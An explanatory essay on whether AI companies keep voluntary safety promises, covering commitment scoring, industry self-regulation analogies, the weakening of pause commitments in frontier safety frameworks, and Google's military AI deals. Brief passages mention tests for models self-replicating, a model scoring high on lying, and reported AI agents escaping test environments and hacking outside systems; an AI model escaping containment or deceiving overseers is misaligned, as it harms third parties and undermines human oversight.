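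Wang and colleagues scored one commitment more strictly than its wording required. Companies had agreed either to set up rewards for reporting flaws or to include AI in an existing reward programme. The researchers scored these options as two separate indicators, so Google, which had done only the second, received 50 percent. The average for this commitment was 34 percent. If either step is enough, as the commitment states, eight of the 16 companies kept it.

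A more serious problem is that the study had no comparison group. It did not score the companies for the period before July 2023, when many of them were already testing their models and publishing technical reports, and it did not score similar companies that never signed. It shows what the companies could demonstrate at the end of 2024, but not how much of it they did because of their promise.

### Do companies keep the promises that pay?

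One explanation for the scores is that companies keep promises when it is good for business. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only Google and Inflection could show that they gave their trust and safety teams real authority, and teams with that authority can delay a product.

To test this explanation, we can sort the indicators by whether keeping the promise would probably help the company. The table shows how many companies earned each point. It leaves out the four watermarking indicators, which did not apply to half the companies, and Palantir's automatic points for model weights.

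| Probably good for the company | Companies | Mostly a cost, or a benefit to others | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 | Join a forum on safety standards | 16 |
| Report unsuitable or banned uses | 15 | Do safety research | 12 |
| Report suitable uses | 12 | Protect children | 11 |
| Report limitations | 12 | Share risk information with companies | 9 |
| Advance privacy | 10 | Support work on major social problems | 9 |
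| Train students and workers in AI | 8 | Have outside experts test models | 8 |
| Have own staff test models | 7 | Join a forum that shares sensitive information | 7 |
| Add AI to an existing reward programme for flaws | 7 | Report risks to society | 7 |
| Set up a new reward programme | 4 | Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Secure model weights | 4 | Report results of adversarial tests | 5 |
| Limit staff access to weights | 3 | Test for every risk listed | 2 |
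| Detect insider threats | 1 | Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| | | Give trust and safety teams authority | 2 |
| | | Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

On average, 8.3 companies earned each point on the left and 6.8 earned each point on the right. The difference is in the expected direction but small. Some of the placements are also debatable, since safety research can attract staff and joining a forum requires very little of a company. Moving those two indicators to the left would widen the gap to 9.1 against 5.6.

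The explanation fails most clearly for model weights. A company that spends heavily on training a model has a strong reason to stop rivals from stealing it, yet the scores for protecting weights are among the lowest in the table. Secrecy is the most likely reason, but it can't explain the low scores for reward programmes, which work only if outsiders know about them. These programmes are cheap and find flaws that would otherwise embarrass the company, but half the companies had no qualifying programme. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI either, though this would have been inexpensive publicity. Wang and colleagues set a high bar here, however, and gave no credit for a $2 million AI education fund from Microsoft and OpenAI because it did not cover everything in the promise.

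Some companies also did things that brought them little obvious profit. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their new models before and after release. IBM and Nvidia published the results of attempts to make their models misbehave, while Google and Meta, which scored higher, did not.

Companies did well when they could earn the point with a document they would have written anyway or by joining an organisation. An average of 14 companies earned the point on each of the four indicators at the top left, which all concern ordinary product documents, compared with 5.5 on each of the other eight on that side. Companies did worst where earning the point meant giving somebody else authority or information. Some of this pattern comes from the scoring method, because the researchers could score only what companies had published. We need evidence from an industry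 where someone measured conduct to learn whether a promise changes it.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the disaster damaged the reputation of the whole industry. By 1990, 14 percent had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30 percent a decade earlier. Nash, who has studied environmental codes in American industry, finds that trade associations adopt such codes where people think an industry is unsafe or can't be trusted.

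In 1989 the chemical industry's main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and required every member to take part. Like the White House commitments, it mostly described activities and left the results to each company. Members had to reduce waste, for example, but could choose by how much. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress each year, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for breaking the rules.

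King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical companies. They used the reports of toxic releases that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and type of production. A company therefore could not look clean just because it was small or made harmless products.

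Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade and improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though this test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were cautious about concluding that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it did not make them better.

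Membership was voluntary, so the companies that joined may have been different to begin with. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this more directly in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), which covered more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies joined Responsible Care as a whole, not plant by plant, so the two economists could use the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join, and then estimate how membership affected a given plant's pollution. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The method assumes that the other plants' characteristics affect a plant's pollution only through membership, which is hard to prove. Still, two studies with different methods both failed to find the improvement that the programme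 promised.

In a separate study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that membership reduced accidents. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its staff, while routine pollution mostly harms people downwind. Together, the two results are better evidence than the AI scores that companies keep the promises that benefit them, because they concern what happened at the plants rather than what companies published.

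King and Lenox suggest that a programme like this could make matters worse by reducing the pressure on careless companies to improve. Before it exists, the public can judge each company by how it responds to criticism. Afterwards, careless companies can point to the same membership as careful ones. The fast firm in the two-firm example does the same when it collects the careful firm's premium by publishing principles.

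King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) reports that the industry later strengthened the programme with outside verification and a system for disciplining members that broke the rules. King's later research found signs that members had begun to produce less toxic waste. King also credits the original study with helping to bring about the changes, so the account is not disinterested. The improvement of the 1990s had causes other than the programme, and Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the main ones were public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

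### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The best-known example of self-regulation that worked comes from American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within months the companies running nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect every plant. Joseph Rees concluded in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* that the institute had greatly improved safety.

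The institute sends teams of experienced engineers, including some from other companies, into each plant to watch the staff at work and rate the plant. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it reveals them when the companies' chief executives meet, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face the others. By contrast, chemical companies in the 1990s assessed themselves, and AI companies that signed the White House commitments could decide what to reveal.

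The plants' owners also had a strong reason to care about each other's conduct, because another serious accident anywhere in the country might have led the government to close every reactor, including the well-run ones. Chemical companies shared a reputation too, but King and Lenox argue that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing public opinion without reducing pollution. A shared threat also doesn't guarantee effort. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to leave the work to others.

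Nuclear companies could not easily do this because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's safety regulator, could shut a plant down. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice, the institute gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant. The regulator inspected the plant each time, and once it ordered a shutdown. The institute's inspectors could therefore rely on a threat that the chemical industry's association lacked, partly because competition law limits how far rival companies can punish each other.

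It also helped that nuclear companies were few and hardly competed. Most sold electricity in their own territory at prices set by state regulators, so a company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a less careful one. A nuclear company's gain from being fast was close to zero, compared with 2 in the two-firm example.

This is one case study without a comparison group, so it is weaker evidence in that respect than the studies of Responsible Care. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to separate the institute's effect from the regulator's. King and Lenox conclude only that self-regulation may need penalties from outsiders who are informed enough to impose them.

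AI companies lack most of these conditions. They compete hard for customers and staff, and no American regulator can close one of their laboratories as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor. OpenAI and Anthropic's agreements with the AI Safety Institute came closest to outside inspection, but the institute could not stop a release. AI companies may be more exposed to each other's accidents than they admit, since a disaster caused by one company's model could lead to strict laws for all of them. Even so, they have not yet given an industry inspectorate the right to enter every laboratory and report what it finds.

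### What other companies disclosed in 2026

Most companies that use AI get much less attention than the White House signatories. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined 1,000 companies in 13 sectors. Fowler (2026), in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, reports that 48 percent had disclosed an AI strategy or guidelines. Of those, 71 percent included principles such as ethical, safe or trustworthy AI, and 76 percent reported that management oversaw AI. People who build or use an AI system need to know a policy to apply it, but only 41 percent of the companies with a strategy or guidelines (about a fifth of the full sample) made their AI policies accessible to employees or required staff to acknowledge them.

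Only 38 percent of companies in the Americas had published an AI policy. Companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa were generally ahead, which Fowler thinks is probably because of the European Union's AI Act. If so, the prospect of a law did more to make companies write policies than the principles that companies everywhere share. The survey also found that 97 percent of companies did not consider the environmental impact of their AI systems, such as energy use, when deciding whether to deploy them. Most of that damage falls on people other than the companies and their customers, so customers have little reason to ask about it.

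The World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) covers 200 of the most influential digital technology companies. None provided evidence of a comprehensive assessment of how the AI systems it develops, buys or uses affect human rights. Some had carried out narrower assessments but disclosed little about which people or systems they covered. Investors managing more than $11 trillion have pressed companies for better evidence through a coalition the Alliance runs. As shareholders, they have more influence than most critics, but they still depend largely on what the companies choose to disclose.

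## Promises to pause development, and their revision

In September 2023, two months after signing the White House commitments, Anthropic went further and made a pause commitment, a promise to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The commitment was part of a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer names dangerous capabilities and says what it will do when a model reaches them. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and three of its main competitors had weakened or dropped their pause commitments.

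### How a safety framework works

A framework of this kind has four parts: a capability that would make a model dangerous, a test for that capability, safeguards the company must have ready, and a pause if they aren't ready.

The first such promise was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which covered catastrophes that could kill thousands of people. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea taken from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its 2023 models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it completed half of the tasks in a test for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

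Anthropic promised to test for level 3 whenever a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective computing power counts better training methods as well as extra hardware. The tests were meant to give a warning when a model had only about a sixth of the effective computing power at which it would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model just below the warning threshold in one test would have almost four times as much effective computing power by the next, and would still need about 50% more to become dangerous.

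Level 3 required two kinds of safeguard. Before training such a model further, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal it. The company could release the model only if experts spent dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get useful help from it and failed. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

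Under the policy, a catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it "acceptable for ours to" pose one too. Anthropic would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" its own and called the pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

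In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI and China's Zhipu. In the extreme, they agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody could enforce the promise. xAI published a full framework six months late, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had not published one by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI.

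Anthropic had a few small lapses in the first year, which outsiders know about because the company disclosed them. Its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) records that the company finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed one set of tests to give the sixfold margin. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the sixfold figure, because it could not predict precisely enough how capable a larger model would be.

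The policy had a larger effect in May 2025. Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that its newest models were unlikely to help novices make chemical or biological weapons, so it applied the level 3 safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. The safeguards required many departments to cooperate and staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests the software blocked.

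Anthropic also narrowed its security standard that month so that it no longer had to protect its models from theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that the threat hardly affected the overall risk. That may be true, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before having to meet it.

### How four companies changed their promises

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would continue developing a model only if the model's risk, after safeguards, was below "critical". The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April, keeps part of this promise. If a model reaches a Critical capability, such as making AI research five times as fast as in 2024 for several months, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

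But the revision also added a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The company presented this as a response to changes among the leading developers. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. These are serious conditions, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of another change, which made testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary.

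In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or release, or run more precise tests, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own use of them might depend on what other developers did. It reasoned that some safeguards do much less good if only one company adopts them. The Future of Life Institute has urged the company to reverse this "backsliding", but has also praised later additions on manipulation and on models used inside the company.

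Meta wrote its earlier framework to meet the Seoul commitments. In it, Meta aimed to keep the risk of catastrophe "within tolerable levels" and said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk. However, the framework counted only catastrophes that the model would uniquely enable, so a rival's equally dangerous model could exempt Meta's from the promise to stop. The 2026 replacement, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of human control to the catastrophes already covered, which were cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with this addition but still lists it among the companies that weakened or dropped a pause commitment.

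Anthropic made the most noticed change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list is more demanding, and Anthropic writes of its measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table shows how the promise to pause changed.

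| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Do not train or release the model | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| February 2026 | Delay the most capable models if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all rivals with such models have strong safeguards | No promise to delay, unless they are far behind |
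| July 2026 | The same, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | No promise to delay, unless they are far behind |

The new policy therefore does not promise a delay in a close race against less careful rivals, the situation that most worries people. The July wording adds little, since a company can always pause.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added duties. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, which must also cover any unreleased models it thinks pose significant extra risks. If it justifies going ahead partly by the risks from other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. It also publishes safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress toward them.

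### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's index, using 37 indicators in six areas and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The table gives the overall results and the grades in the two areas closest to pause commitments.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
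| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Small differences decided some of the grades. A D- starts at 0.7, so xAI failed by 0.05, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. Existential safety, which concerns keeping control of very advanced AI, was every company's weakest area.

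The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, and argued that this had damaged safety frameworks generally. Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, said companies had once promised to release systems only with suitable safety measures and were now planning to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic had rewritten its framework four months earlier but still got the best grade for it.

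The index is open to reasonable objections. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI and that several panel members share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral, one of the four, told Axios that the method penalises models like its own, which customers can download, modify and fit with their own safety controls. The reviewers chose how to weigh the evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use.

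These objections count more against the grades than against the finding on pause commitments. A less worried panel might have given Anthropic a B or Mistral a D, but anyone can check the finding by comparing the old and new policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic openly says it changed its approach.

### The dispute over Anthropic's rewrite

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that a pause by one careful company would mostly help less careful ones. Anthropic likewise says in the new policy that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

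The case for continuing is only as strong as the evidence that a company's research and example restrain its rivals, and that effect is very hard to measure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five companies has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, so the chance that at least one does is about 9.6 percent. If one company stops, the chance falls to 7.8 percent. But if its absence makes the other four less careful, so that each now has a 2.5 percent chance, the total returns to 9.6 percent and the pause has not reduced the risk. Each of the five companies could also make the same argument for continuing.

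Karnofsky's second argument is that the early thresholds were badly drawn. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The safeguards for later levels also looked out of reach. A RAND report described the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

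The downsides of a pause also affected how the company judged its own models. Karnofsky felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model had not reached the next threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling out that level of capability was becoming harder and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like, and it replaced the policy two weeks later.

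Critics can use the same facts to argue that a promise is weak if the company that stands to lose by keeping it also decides when it applies. Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

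Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the policy included an exception in case rivals were careless. The policy did describe a procedure for changing it. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that the 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency and that Anthropic broadened it a year later. Karnofsky also describes the old promise to pause as "implied", but the 2023 text reads "we commit to pause". He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that the promise was binding.

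Williams and Freund, who work at a research institute on AI governance, initially disliked the rewrite but came to see it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. But they note that breaking an explicit promise would have drawn attention from the public and perhaps regulators, while a report in which the company admits to high risk and explains why it is continuing will draw much less. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting.

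Anthropic soon reached the point that Karnofsky had worried about. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect the pace of progress to double, plausibly because AI is doing much of the work. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Karnofsky had thought that at about this stage the old policy would require protection against state-backed thieves, which Anthropic could achieve only by pausing, possibly for years, or by doing something almost as drastic. The new policy did not require a pause, and Anthropic had released a new model the day before the filing. The comparison with the old policy is not exact, because Anthropic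 reworded the threshold in April and July.

Outside review has shown some of the value of the new reports. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster.

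Anthropic accepted the moderate burden of the level 3 safeguards, then gave up the promise to pause when it faced the prospect of a much larger burden. The critics' claim that the promises lasted only until they imposed any burden is therefore a little too strong.

### Frameworks in law

The best argument for the frameworks is that they spread. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within months of its own, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. Anthropic had hoped for this kind of race to the top, although the leading companies later weakened their promises too.

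The law now requires some developers to have frameworks. California's SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused.

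Neither American law requires a company to pause at a particular threshold. The European code comes closer, because signatories agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable, though they also propose the standard for what is acceptable.

Requiring a company to follow its own published promises gives it a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. According to Gallagher, it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained a separate, voluntary document, so Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without changing its legal duties. SB 53 also lets a company change the framework it files if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

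Gallagher describes three disputes that show how hard it is to hold companies to their frameworks:

- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity capability High. OpenAI's framework requires such a model to have safeguards against its pursuing goals of its own before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. The framework mentions such autonomy when it describes the risk, but does not make it a condition of the safeguard.
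- **Google** released an updated reasoning mode that month which scored more than twice as high on one test as the model it was supposedly based on. It first said that the older model's safety tests covered the update, then that it had run additional ones.
- **xAI** promised in August 2025 not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a standard honesty test. A week later it released one that scored 71.9 percent. It said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

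No independent body had to settle any of these disputes before the release, and Gallagher reports no penalties. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic was earning money at a rate of nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, or about $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

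### Requests for limits on every company

Williams and Freund pointed out in early 2026 that a company that can't safely pause alone should want a law that makes its rivals slow down too. They thought Anthropic was doing less to promote such laws than its own argument required. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

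On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law that would require the leading developers to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

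Such a law would apply to rivals too, like the liability charge in the two-firm example, so it would change the incentives Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause commitment.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes an industry shaping regulation to serve itself, for instance through rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable, since a compulsory wait could make it harder for followers to catch up, and the companies asking for rules would know best how to satisfy them. But Amodei's plan targets the leading developers, including Anthropic, and would let the government stop their training. The charge would be stronger if the final rules placed heavy costs on small companies or gave the leaders control over the tests.

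On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

Such an agreement needs a measure of ability that every company accepts. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published the company's own figures and offered to work on the idea. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at practical tasks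 without making it better at predicting text. A company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

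## Google's pledge against weapons work, 2018 to 2026

Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons was easier to understand than the pause commitments, which depended on difficult tests of what a model could do. Google made the pledge after thousands of employees protested against a military contract, and removed it in February 2025. In April 2026 the company reportedly accepted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government customer use an AI model for any legal purpose, with no further limits set by the supplier.

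### Project Maven and the promises of 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage faster with software that recognised objects and people. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the military used this kind of analysis when choosing targets, although Google was not building a weapon.

AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt* describes how Liz Fong-Jones, a Google engineer, drew attention to Maven in an internal blog post, and how many colleagues feared that the military would use their work to single out people to kill. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition and about a dozen reportedly resigned in protest, according to The Week's *Project Maven*. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Google had said the contract was worth only $9 million, but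 leaked emails showed that managers hoped the work would grow to as much as $250 million a year.

A few days later Google published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue. It would not design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

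Google bought DeepMind, now its main AI laboratory, in 2014. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the terms of the sale ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. In 2018 DeepMind also pledged not to help anyone make, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person making the decision. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, signed the pledge too.

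The principles affected at least one large decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary security certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

The wording also did not cover general-purpose products such as cloud services and language models, because injury is not their "principal purpose", even if an army uses them to plan an attack. Google decided how to interpret the phrase, and nobody outside the company could enforce the pledge.

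### The Nimbus contract with Israel

In 2021, while the pledges were still in force, Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract prevented the companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular parts of the government.

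Google has said the contract is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads" related to weapons or intelligence. But training documents leaked in 2022 indicated that Google's face detection, object tracking and other AI tools were available to Israeli government departments, including the defence ministry. In October 2025, reporters described another term, under which Google and Amazon would use a secret code to alert Israel if a foreign court or police force made them hand over Israeli data. Google denied evading its legal obligations.

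If the reports are right, Google gave up the most practical way to enforce its own principles. The reported terms would have barred it from cutting off an Israeli intelligence unit, as Microsoft did in 2025.

Google's employees protested against Nimbus for years without ending it. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 people after sit-ins at its offices, and it dismissed more soon afterwards. The next month about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5 percent of the lab's staff, signed a letter urging Google to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*.

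### The removal of the pledges

On 4 February 2025 Google published new AI Principles that no longer listed applications it would not pursue. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post, writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to protect people and support national security.

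Under the new principles, Google goes ahead with work if it thinks the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. It also promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. The old list ruled out certain work in advance, and an outsider could have recognised a clear breach, such as a guidance system for a missile. Google can now approve such a system if it judges the benefits large enough. Hassabis later said that "nothing's changed about our principles", which Turner calls impossible to reconcile with the announcement, though Hassabis may have meant that Google's values were the same.

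Google openly dropped the pledge 14 months before the Pentagon agreement. That was more honest than leaving it on the website while breaking it. The decision also shows how little protection the pledge gave once Google's leaders no longer agreed with it.

### What the Pentagon agreement permits

In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its AI contracts to allow any lawful use, and it later labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing. Google signed its agreement on 27 April, according to a person familiar with it cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) notes that the agreement amended an existing $200 million contract.

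Google confirmed the amendment but did not publish it. The terms come from a report in The Information, which Reuters could not verify.

| Reported term | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" | Google sets no limits beyond the law |
| Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions | Google cannot stop a lawful use that it objects to |
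| Google must help adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request | If the model refuses a lawful task, the government can have the refusal removed |
| Both sides agree that the AI is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control" | The two sides state a shared intention, but the Pentagon takes on no clear duty |

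The lawyers object that the last term's "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and that the other terms leave Google no way to act on it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Beatrice Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, while Google's did not. He added that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine the guarantee. OpenAI also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

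Limiting AI to "lawful" uses may do little to restrict surveillance. American law limits the government's power to search people or intercept their messages. But legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that agencies can buy data companies have already collected and give it to an AI system, which can combine scattered details into a full picture of someone's life. An agency could do this to millions of people without breaking the law. Under the reported terms, Google could object to this use but could not refuse it.

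The risk from autonomous weapons is less immediate. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini, Google's main AI model, are too large and slow to run on a drone. The researcher was more concerned that the contract would set a precedent for later systems. A large model could still suggest targets from a data centre, and the contract does not define how much human oversight is "appropriate".

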